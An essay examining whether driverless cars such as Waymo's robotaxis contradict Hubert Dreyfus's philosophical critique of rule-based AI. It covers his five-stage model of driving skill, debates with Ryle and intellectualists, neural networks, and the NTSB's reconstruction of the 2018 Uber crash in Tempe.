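# Can self-driving cars have the practical skill and situational understanding that Hubert Dreyfus denied to computers?

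## Dreyfus's critique of computers and how driverless cars work

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who held that human skill rests on know-how, the ability to do something well, rather than on knowledge of facts or rules about it. He argued that a computer working from facts and rules could not have know-how, and he often used driving as an example of a skill. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in many cities. Whether these apparent counterexamples really contradict him depends on exactly what he denied and how the cars work.

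### What Dreyfus attacked

Hubert Dreyfus studied philosophy at Harvard, with research years in Freiburg, Louvain and Paris, and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1960, according to the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam*. His students there told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive, according to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001). His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence (AI). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem.

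Dreyfus's assessment in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) was unkind. He described a field that kept having early successes and then stalling, and he compared its members to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and went on expecting gold. RAND released the paper over Newell and Simon's objections. At MIT, Seymour Papert drafted a long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Objections from AI researchers also delayed Dreyfus's tenure. He eventually got it, then moved to Berkeley in 1968 and stayed there. He expanded the RAND paper into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He also wrote *Mind over Machine* (1986) with his brother Stuart.

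These works mainly criticized what Brey calls symbolic AI. Its builders assumed that intelligence is information processing, that a system must represent information in symbols before it can process it, and that formal rules do the processing. A formal rule depends only on a symbol's form, not its meaning, so a program given the symbol "dog" does whatever its rules prescribe for that string of letters.

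Dreyfus distinguished several assumptions that were usually held together. The psychological assumption is that people think by applying rules to symbols. The more modest epistemological assumption is that, however people actually think, someone can write down what they know as rules that hold regardless of context, and a machine following those rules will reproduce their intelligent behaviour. He also identified a biological assumption, that the brain implements a symbol system, and an ontological one, that the knowable world consists of independent, determinate elements. An engineer can build a self-driving car without the psychological assumption, but she needs the epistemological one if she means to program the car by hand, and Dreyfus aimed his main argument at that assumption.

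Brey illustrates the problem of applying rules with the word "hot", which can mean high in temperature or peppery. A program needs a rule for choosing between these senses, such as choosing "peppery" if the text is about a spicy dish. But a text about a spicy dish may also call a plate hot because it came out of the oven, so the rule for choosing needs a further rule, and so on. The premises are that every rule needs conditions of application, that in everyday life those conditions depend on context, and that a rule for reading the context needs such conditions too. It follows that either the rules never end or the programmer stops somewhere and the machine makes mistakes in the cases the rules don't cover.

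Dreyfus's 1965 paper used the example of betting on horses. He granted that a program could do well using a horse's age, jockey and past performance, perhaps better than the average handicapper. But sometimes the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, but if it excluded them it would sometimes lose to an intelligent human. Philosophers often call this difficulty the frame problem. A plainer name is the relevance problem, since the system has to find which of the many facts available to it matter now.

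Both versions of the argument apply only to machines that work out context from explicit rules and discrete facts. Dreyfus explicitly left open the possibility of a machine that picks up context in some other way. He wrote that further progress would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He sorted intelligent activities into four classes: rote association, simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, complex formal tasks such as chess, and "non-formal" behaviour, which covers everyday activity in situations that no one has defined in advance. People learn non-formal activities from examples and do them without consulting rules. He thought digital computers were hopeless at these activities. He did not list driving, but it clearly belongs in the non-formal class.

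The next decades partly supported Dreyfus's critique. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* traces the history through microworlds, simplified closed domains in which a program succeeds because its designer has fixed everything relevant in advance. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. Around 1970, programs meant to understand children's stories failed because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. In 1967 Minsky had expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was among the hardest science had ever taken on. Researchers went back to isolated domains and built expert systems, programs for narrow professional tasks such as diagnosing blood diseases.

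Dreyfus observed in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. He had also written that the obstacle in a finite formal game was only a practical one, though he wrongly thought that programs were probably close to the practical limit.

### What he put in the place of rules

Dreyfus's own account starts from skilled coping, his name for fluent action that responds to a situation without deliberation or rule-following. From the German philosopher Martin Heidegger he took the idea that people first meet the world as a setting for what they are doing, and only later, if at all, as a collection of objects with properties. A carpenter at work sees her hammer as a thing for driving nails, but during a break-in she might see it as a weapon, in both cases without first listing its weight and shape and then working out a use. She can do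 this because she has a background, an unstated familiarity with things, people and practices against which a situation makes sense. From the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty he took the idea that much of this familiarity belongs to the body, which has learned to perceive and move in ways that suit its surroundings. Brey illustrates this kind of intelligence with the example of someone who has locked the car keys inside the car at the supermarket. The goal could be to get the keys, to drive the car or just to get home, and a wire hanger lying in the street becomes a relevant fact only once the person has begun to look for a way in. According to Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, Dreyfus opposed the view that people cope with the world by applying knowledge to it, and held instead that coping comes first and theory comes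 afterwards, to help where spontaneous common sense runs out.

### The parts of a driverless car

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. It uses sensors to detect its position and surroundings. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave desert, which none of them finished. The favourite, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, carried satellite positioning, radar, cameras and lasers, as The New Atlantis reported. Most driverless taxis today carry much the same sensors, with the lasers in the form of lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light.

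Satellite positioning is precise only to within a couple of metres, as Matei Ciocarlie points out in Columbia Engineering's *Faculty Tech Talk*, which is not enough on its own to keep a car in its lane. Many developers therefore prepare a detailed map of the streets beforehand, with lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car compares its sensor readings with this map to work out its position much more precisely.

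In an interview with Ross, *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*, Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute says the software has to handle perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a cyclist and a van, each with a position, a size and a speed. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, which is probably further out in the lane because the van is in the way. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the car, such as slowing down and leaving room. A last stage, control, converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Pratt thought prediction was by far the most troublesome of the three because the system has to anticipate human beings. He said the problem would be much simpler if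 all the other cars were automated.

Described this way, the car looks rather like the kind of machine Dreyfus criticised, because it breaks a scene into separate objects and computes over them. But engineers no longer write most of the steps by hand as rules. Networks trained on examples do much of the processing, and some developers have replaced the separate stages with a single trained network. So we can't tell from the block diagram alone whether his argument applies.

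SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 a person drives, perhaps with the help of warnings or emergency braking. Level 1 systems assist with either steering or speed and Level 2 systems with both, but the person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives within set limits, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system also drives within limits, but it doesn't need a person to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would drive itself anywhere a human could. The levels describe who is responsible for each part of the driving, not how skillfully the car drives.

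The driverless taxis now in service belong to Level 4, which limits them to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A company can widen this domain. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was adding that area to its service within a week. A regulator can also restrict where the cars may drive. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, after incidents that included three of its cars entering an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the company also restricted its freeway driving elsewhere.

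The cars also get remote assistance, in which a person at a distance answers a question sent by the car or suggests a path while the onboard software keeps driving. (Steering the car from afar is called remote driving.) Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles, according to state figures reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In 1965 Dreyfus recommended that people and digital computers divide the work between them for the time being, with the person seeing what matters and the machine doing the counting. In remote assistance, the machine does nearly everything and the person helps when it gets stuck.

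### Where the cars run in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It began in 2009 as a project inside Google and took its present name in 2016. Paoletto reports that it was running in 15 American cities by November 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants five times as many by the end of 2027. Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures for each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates from the start of September. They range from more than 1,200 cars over some 860 square kilometres around San Francisco to a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver, with more than 900 in Los Angeles.

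The most reliable numbers come from California, where companies must report to the state. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and about 50% more than in September 2025. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter across all its cities, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But miles overstate how much service riders receive, since nearly 48% of those driven in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard.

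The Chinese company Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which has fully driverless cars in China and Abu Dhabi. Baidu began road tests in London in July 2026 with safety staff in the cars, and hopes to carry the public there in 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

Dreyfus died on April 22, 2017, and saw almost none of this. That July, Software Engineering Daily's *Self-Driving Deep Learning with Lex Fridman Holiday Repeat* (2017) still described fully autonomous cars as pilot projects in simpler conditions. A web search turns up no remark by Dreyfus on autonomous vehicles, though he may well have made one in a lecture or interview that search engines do not reach. The closest result is a note by the geographer Jeremy Crampton about a filmed interview with Dreyfus, which Elden (2015) passed on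 in *An Existential Ride w/ Hubert Dreyfus*. Crampton wondered what Dreyfus would say about AI with a body, that is, robots. Any view of driverless cars attributed to Dreyfus is therefore an extrapolation from what he wrote about other machines and about human drivers.

### Three claims about the car

The question of whether a car can have what Dreyfus denied to computers combines three claims that need different evidence: that the car drives well, that it drives by know-how, and that it understands the situations it is in.

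Crash records, traffic violations and the number of times a car needs help are evidence of how well it drives. A car might do well on all of these and still lack know-how in Dreyfus's sense. Dreyfus allowed for this possibility in 1965, when he distinguished trying to copy human thinking from trying to get the same results by other means. He rejected the arguments for the first, but conceded that nothing he had said up to that point ruled out a computer that handled the same information in its own way. He then argued against that too, using the example of the horses. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but nobody thinks it has a feel for numbers. To find out whether a car drives by anything like know-how, one has to look at how it acquired its ability and how its software produces the driving.

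Situational understanding means grasping what is happening in a scene and what it calls for, not just detecting the objects in it. If a car drives into a lane closed off with cones, it may have failed to detect the cones, which is a failure of perception, or it may have detected them all without grasping that they close the lane, which is a failure of understanding. A bystander might not be able to tell which failure occurred. This kind of understanding doesn't require the ability to drive, since a passenger who has never held a licence can see that the lane is closed.

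The claims that a car drives well, has know-how or understands can also each be about the cars on the road in 2026 or about any possible car. Dreyfus's arguments were mostly about what is possible for digital computers that work on explicit, discrete information. A taxi that blunders into roadworks therefore doesn't prove him right about what is possible, and one that drives very well proves him wrong only if it is the kind of machine he had in mind.

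People with no stake in Dreyfus's philosophy have also blurred the line between what computers cannot do now and what they can never do. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane chose a left turn across oncoming traffic as a model case of work that computers could not easily take over. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes them as saying that articulating the driver's knowledge and putting it into software was enormously difficult. They limited this claim with the words "at present", but they assumed that someone would have to articulate the knowledge before a machine could use it, which human drivers mostly cannot do.

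## What driving skill is: the Dreyfus five-stage account

Dreyfus's case against computers, applied to driving, is that expert drivers do not apply rules, computers only apply rules, and therefore computers cannot drive expertly. The second premise depends on how engineers build computers, and cars that learn from examples cast some doubt on it. The first premise depends on what people do when they drive.

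Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a computer might get the same results in a different way. Dreyfus had already considered this possibility in 1965. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus addressed it by arguing that a program built from an expert's rules will be competent at best, because no amount of rules and facts can replace a memory of how tens of thousands of real situations turned out.

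### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the distinction between know-how and knowledge of facts, or knowing-that. A person can know that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road without knowing how to stop one there. Ryle opposed what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that doing something intelligently always means first considering a proposition about how to do it and then acting on it.

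Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart. He may still play stupidly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how to apply it to the position on the board.

Ryle (1949) set out the regress argument at more length in *The Concept of Mind*. It starts from the legend's own premise that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers, intelligently, some proposition about how to do it. But considering a proposition is also an act, and people do it well or badly. A man about to swim out to someone drowning could call to mind thousands of maxims, including cooking recipes, and it takes sense to pick a relevant one. By the premise, he can pick sensibly only if he first considers how to pick, and that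 act needs another before it, so nobody would ever get started. Since people do act intelligently, the premise is false.

A learner driver who knows the rule "slow down for bends" has the same trouble. The rule doesn't specify how much to slow for a particular bend, and if she learns a second rule for wet bends, she still has to judge whether the road is wet enough for it to apply. Dreyfus later argued that programs that need a rule for choosing between rules face the same regress.

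The regress argument is too weak to establish premise 1, however. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates it with assembly instructions. If using instructions always required further instructions, the series would never end, so people must be able to exercise at least some skills without instructions. Expert driving may or may not be one of those skills. Finding out requires a description of expert driving, which the Dreyfus brothers tried to give.

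### The five stages at the wheel

The US Air Force paid for the five-stage model. As Hubert Dreyfus told Shields, Dorn and colleagues (1996), in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate*, an officer named Jack Thorpe objected to making pilots memorise rules for emergencies, and offered him money to think about the problem. Hubert and his brother Stuart knew nothing about pilots, so they decided to think about cars and drivers and change these to planes and pilots when they handed the work in. Hubert had always assumed, like most of the philosophers he had read, that learners start from concrete examples and gradually abstract rules from them. Stuart, a mathematician who had read no philosophy, asked himself how he had actually learned to drive and concluded that the order was the opposite, from abstract rules to particular cases.

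*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) took its examples from flying, chess and foreign languages. Some of the stages had different names then, and the last was "mastery", for moments when an expert becomes wholly absorbed. The later version, which Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarised in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, again uses drivers as examples.

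A novice gets rules that mention only things he can recognise without experience. For example, his instructor tells him to change into second gear when the speedometer needle points to ten. The Dreyfus brothers compare him to a computer following a program. If he follows the rule on a hill or with a heavy load, the car stalls.

An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to change gear by sound, shifting up when the motor seems to be racing and down when it seems to be straining. She also starts to notice how other people drive, and can tell a drunk or distracted driver from one who is impatient but alert. The brothers thought words could not teach her this and that she needed a few well-chosen examples. She follows maxims, which, unlike the novice's rules, are useless to someone who doesn't already know what a straining engine sounds like.

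With more experience, the number of things a driver might attend to becomes overwhelming. Competent drivers cope by choosing a plan, which determines what matters and what they can ignore. For a driver in a hurry, comfort and courtesy count for less. Leaving the freeway on a curved off-ramp, the competent driver attends to his speed, not the gears. He considers the road surface and how pressed he is for time, and may conclude that he is going too fast. He must then decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot altogether or brake. Nobody can give him a list of all the situations he might meet, so he has to choose a plan without being sure of it, and he feels responsible for the result. The Dreyfus brothers argue that only learners who let themselves become emotionally involved at this stage progress further.

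The proficient driver can now recognize a problem without working it out. Coming to a bend in the rain, she feels in the seat of her pants that she is going dangerously fast. She still has to decide what to do, and may lose valuable time deciding. According to Stuart Dreyfus, learning how to react takes longer than learning to see the problem because there are far more ways of reacting to a situation than of seeing it.

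On the same off-ramp, an expert lifts off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake without weighing alternatives: "What must be done, simply is done." The expert's brain has split situations that look alike to a proficient driver into smaller classes, each with its own response. The number of classes needed is a guess. The brothers cited an estimate that a chess master can tell apart roughly 50,000 types of position, and Stuart later cited 100,000. The brothers thought driving probably needed about as many as chess.

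The Dreyfus brothers derived the five stages in their 1980 report by systematising what performers said about how their task looked to them as they improved. They distrusted laboratory experiments for removing the familiar context on which they thought skill depends, but they did cite one about a logical puzzle. In one version, people had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about arbitrary symbols. In the other, they had to choose which envelopes to turn over to test the rule that a sealed letter must carry a fivepenny stamp. The logic is the same in both, but of 24 people, 22 got the envelopes right and only 7 got the symbols right. If people solved such puzzles by applying a formal rule, the subject matter should make no difference. However, those who succeeded with the envelopes may have been applying a more specific rule about postage.

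Hubert Dreyfus told Shields and colleagues about a more relevant finding, on pilots, that he and Stuart had come across among Air Force documents. Instructors taught beginners to scan the cockpit instruments in a fixed order and assumed that all pilots did the same. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors scanned in different orders in different situations. This is good evidence that the instructors had dropped the rule they taught, though they may have been following another one. It is also a problem for the Dreyfus model, which relies on performers' reports, because the instructors were wrong about how they scanned.

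### Rules that run unnoticed

Edward Feigenbaum, who built some of the best-known expert systems, thought that some experts could not state their rules because their knowledge had been "compiled", a computing term for translating a program into a form that the machine can run directly. People think about each step when they learn to tie their shoes, but not once that knowledge is compiled. On this view, the expert driver still follows rules but has stopped noticing them.

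Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that an expert who has to produce rules goes back to the ones he learned in school. In their view, he remembers those rules but no longer uses them, whereas Feigenbaum supposed that he was following rules he had forgotten. Feigenbaum himself complained that experts would accept a rule he suggested and then add that it stops being true once you have seen enough patients or rocks. He feared that their knowledge would turn out to be ten thousand special cases, which is what the brothers thought expert knowledge was.

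The gear change shows a weakness in the compiling account. A driver who had compiled the novice's rule would change up at ten miles an hour without noticing, and would stall on the hill. Experienced drivers don't do this, so any rule they follow must be one that nobody taught them and that they never consciously had in mind. The shoe-tying example gives no reason to believe in such rules.

Such rules may still exist. In 1980 Dreyfus and Dreyfus admitted that they had no argument in principle against the brain storing its experience as abstract rules. They said only that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it does. Ryle's regress doesn't rule out such rules either. Ryle dismissed "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion, since a fool could have any amount of it and still not know how to use it. But a compiled rule runs as a program does, without anyone needing to know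 how to use it, so the regress stops at the hardware.

This is a problem for the argument, because "apply rules" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means consulting a rule and then acting on it, as the novice does with the speedometer, then premise 1 is very plausible, but computers don't apply rules in that sense either, since a processor executes its instructions without considering them. If it means that the underlying process works by rules, then hand-written programs certainly apply rules, but nobody has shown that the brains of expert drivers don't. Comparing the novice to a computer following a program makes it easy to confuse the two meanings.

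Stuart Dreyfus sought direct evidence by having Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. With the sums occupying his analytical mind, Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker but still master-level opponent. It seems that a master can play fast chess very well without the kind of conscious attention that addition takes.

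This is one man playing one game, and Stuart reports no scores, no count of mistakes in the adding and no games without the adding for comparison. Kaplan could have lost some of his strength and still outplayed a weaker opponent. More seriously, a player using compiled rules could have done the same. The 1980 report cites experiments by Schneider and Shiffrin suggesting that practice makes simple search and detection tasks automatic and frees attention for other tasks, whatever the mechanism. Stuart also cites a brain-imaging study that found different patterns of activity in amateurs and grandmasters during play, but he concedes that it doesn't show what the brain is doing in either group.

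### Whether know-how is a kind of knowing-that

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked Ryle's distinction. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their definition, on which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some relevant way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she grasps this "under a practical mode of presentation". They need the last condition because a non-swimmer can watch someone doing the crawl and know that this is a way to swim, yet still be unable to swim. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the condition doesn't solve the problem. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, found no reason in their paper to take the proposal seriously.

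Stanley and Williamson's later paper *Skill* argues that knowing how to do something can be knowledge of a fact even when the person acts automatically, as expert drivers do. It reuses an example of Stanley's. A baseball outfielder catches a fly ball automatically, and he raises his mitt at the right moment just as automatically. If acting automatically showed that knowing how to catch is not knowledge of a fact, it would show the same about knowing when to raise the mitt. But knowing when to do something looks like a clear case of knowledge of a fact.

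The answer applies equally to braking, so intellectualism weakens premise 1 less than one might expect. Stanley and Williamson don't claim that Hannah consults a fact before she pedals. Ryle aimed his regress argument at acts of considering propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against recasting it as an argument about mental states of grasping propositions, which his present-day opponents usually have in mind. Both sides can agree that the expert slows for the curve without consulting anything.

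A review of Stanley's book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that he argued from the meaning of sentences containing "knows how", not from studies of how people move, and that he allowed for a conflict with cognitive science. He wrote that know-how might turn out to be "the phlogiston of folk psychology", phlogiston being the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Even if his theory were true, it would be of little use to an engineer, because the expert might be able to express the fact she knows about how to take the bend only by taking it and saying "like this". Dreyfus could still deny that anyone could write her knowledge down as rules that hold regardless of context.

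### Thought and concepts in expert driving

Dreyfus and Dreyfus went beyond premise 1 when they wrote that the expert normally "does not even think". In a survey of Dreyfus's main commitments, Londen notes that the philosopher Barbara Montero and others have disputed this picture of expertise on empirical grounds. Other critics in the survey make the milder point that judging and reflecting can put people in a better position to respond fluently.

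The brothers granted some of this. They said the best experts think before they act when there is time, but they think about whether they are seeing the situation in the right way. Hubert's example was an Israeli fighter pilot who had just shot down a very good opponent and assumed the next one was just as skilled. He could make no sense of the man's manoeuvres and was getting into serious trouble until he realised his opponent was a beginner. Gehrman and Schwenkler write in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* that Hubert also accepted that people have to monitor themselves when they use a skill in difficult or unfamiliar circumstances.

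Ryle, whom people often take for an ally of Dreyfus, saw skill differently. For Ryle, a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark walks with skill because he thinks what he is doing, is ready for emergencies and learns from each step. Someone strolling along a pavement without minding his steps walks from habit. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* that Ryle meant skill and habit to differ in kind. Dreyfus's examples of purposive activity that needs no accompanying thought include driving to the office, and people do sometimes find they have made all the right turns without knowing they were doing so. Ryle would probably have called that habit.

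Still, a driver can think without applying rules, as when she concentrates hard on a wobbling cyclist without applying any rule about cyclists. The critics give good reason to drop the claim that experts don't think, and to limit premise 1 to familiar situations, but they don't show that experts calculate.

John McDowell objected that Dreyfus had the wrong idea of concepts. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell held that experience already draws on the same conceptual capacities that people use when they ask whether their reasons are good. Dreyfus attacked this view in his 2005 presidential address to American philosophers, and Gehrman and Schwenkler recall that he likened it to a vulture feeding on a carcass.

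Suppose a driver slows down for a bend and, when her passenger asks why, replies that the road is wet. McDowell would say that she can answer because the bend already looked to her like one to slow down for, and the concepts in her answer were part of how she saw it. On Dreyfus's view, the road simply prompted her to slow down, and concepts came in only when she stepped back to answer, which changed the experience.

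White, in *Hubert Dreyfus: Skillful Coping and the Nature of Everyday Expertise*, reports a distinction by Joseph Rouse that partly eases this dispute. Calling the driver's response conceptual may mean that a concept was present and operating in it, or only that it is appropriate to judge the response by rational standards. Dreyfus's descriptions are evidence against the first claim but not the second, since a driver who isn't thinking about wet roads can still slow down for a good reason. McDowell doesn't need to say that she applied a rule, so premise 1 can survive whether he or Dreyfus is right.

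### What an observer could check

Much of the five-stage account describes what driving is like for the driver, and there is no way to check that in a car. The rest describes what the driver does. Sorting the brothers' examples gives roughly this:

| Stage | What an observer could check | What only the driver can report |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at ten miles an hour, whatever the hill or load | Recalling a rule and obeying it |
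| Advanced beginner | Changes gear to suit the hill and load; reacts differently to drunk and to impatient drivers | Hearing the engine as straining |
| Competent | Takes time to judge the speed on the off-ramp, and more time to respond | Feeling overloaded, then responsible; relief or fright afterwards |
| Proficient | Notices the excess speed at once, but is slower to act on it | Feeling that the car is going too fast; having to decide what to do |
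| Expert | Slows promptly and by the right amount, with different responses to bends that look alike | No sense of choosing |

Prompt braking is no evidence that a self-driving car resembles the expert driver. A person who is slow to brake for the bend may well have had to work out that she was going too fast, because people calculate slowly and can attend to only a few things at once. But a computer can get through a very long calculation in the time it takes to move a foot, so a car that slows promptly might be doing what the competent driver does, only much faster.

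A better test is how finely a driver distinguishes between situations, because that shows in how she drives. An engineer can check whether a car slows more for a wet bend than for a dry one of the same shape, or gives more room to a weaving car than to one that is merely in a hurry. Hubert Dreyfus told Shields and colleagues that only experts can recognise an expert in ethics, but that tennis and driving have an external criterion: "it works if you're good at it".

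Taking one bend well is little evidence of driving skill. Ryle noted that a soldier may hit the bull's-eye by luck, so we judge his skill by his other shots and by how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey but is ready for one. His readiness would show in his response to the donkey, and it already shows in how he handles the controls when nothing is happening. Engineers can test a car in this way without knowing what, if anything, it experiences. But Ryle did not think that good performance was always enough to show skill. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a circus seal can do its tricks flawlessly, but he credited the people responsible for them. He also expected a skilled performer to be ready to notice and correct lapses and to learn from the example of others.

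## Cars that learn from examples instead of rules

Dreyfus thought expert drivers do without rules about driving, such as "slow down for bends", and a self-driving car's software need not contain any either. Its processor still executes instructions, as every processor does, so whether computers only apply rules depends on what the rules are about.

### Rules for the processor and rules about driving

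A typical processor instruction multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. In a hand-written driving program, the programmer combines such instructions to carry out a rule, such as "if the gap to the car ahead is under two seconds, brake". She can point to the line of code that contains the rule, and a number in that line represents the gap because she decided it would.

A neural network uses the same kinds of instruction differently. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. After many layers of units, the network produces other numbers, such as the coordinates of a path. The programmer writes the instructions for multiplying and adding, but the weights come from training. With different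 weights, much the same program could sort photographs of birds. If the car slows for bends, it does so because of its weights, not because someone wrote a rule about bends.

Dreyfus drew much the same distinction in 1972. He pointed out that planets don't solve differential equations as they go round the sun, although equations describe their motion. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a cyclist's nervous system, by solving the equations that describe it. The computer would then be applying rules about chemistry and electricity, not cycling. So by his account, a machine can run entirely on instructions without following rules about its task.

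By the late 1980s neural networks were popular again, and the Dreyfus brothers cautiously welcomed them. Their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* traced two research programmes back to the 1950s, one using computers to manipulate symbols and the other using them to model the brain. The second produced Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns, but work on it had almost stopped by 1970 after Minsky and Papert attacked it in a book. The brothers thought the book had proved much less than people supposed, because its mathematics covered only single-layer networks. They also complained that many AI researchers confused a computer's zeros and ones, which have no meaning of their own, with symbols that a programmer has given a meaning.

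*Rejecting Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023) makes a similar point about modern networks. A network can run on an ordinary computer, but the numbers inside it don't explicitly stand for anything, since no engineer assigned them a meaning.

Training might still produce rules about driving that nobody chose. Many researchers think networks discover features for themselves, with edges in the early layers and larger shapes in the later ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus admitted that one can always call a unit a feature detector by inventing a name for whatever set of inputs activates it. They denied that such features form a theory of the subject, because training on one more example can change what some units detect.

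Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, proposed testing whether several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights all develop the same features. He reported that researchers had looked for such shared features in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and had found none.

NETtalk was one small network, and driving models may be different. Researchers can study them by probing, which usually means training a small extra model to estimate some quantity, such as where the car ahead will be in two seconds, from the driving model's internal numbers. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this approach to link errors in a model's internal predictions to the paths it plans. A successful probe is good evidence that the network contains information about the other car, but not that it uses this information according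 to a rule anyone could state.

The premise that computers only apply rules is therefore false in the sense that Dreyfus's argument requires. A trained network may contain rules about driving, but it doesn't have to. The premise is true of the parts of a car's software that people write by hand, and a fatal crash in 2018 shows how those parts can fail.

### Fixed categories and the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her from moment to moment.

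The software assigned each object it detected to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane, and that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was. It did not assign a destination to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could predict that she would cross if it classed her as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her movement. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it used none of the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

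| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
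| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as something that had just appeared, even though she had been crossing the road for several seconds. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the crash. At that speed, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction at that point would still have left enough room to stop.

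When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in the delay because of false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. For about five of the last six seconds, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

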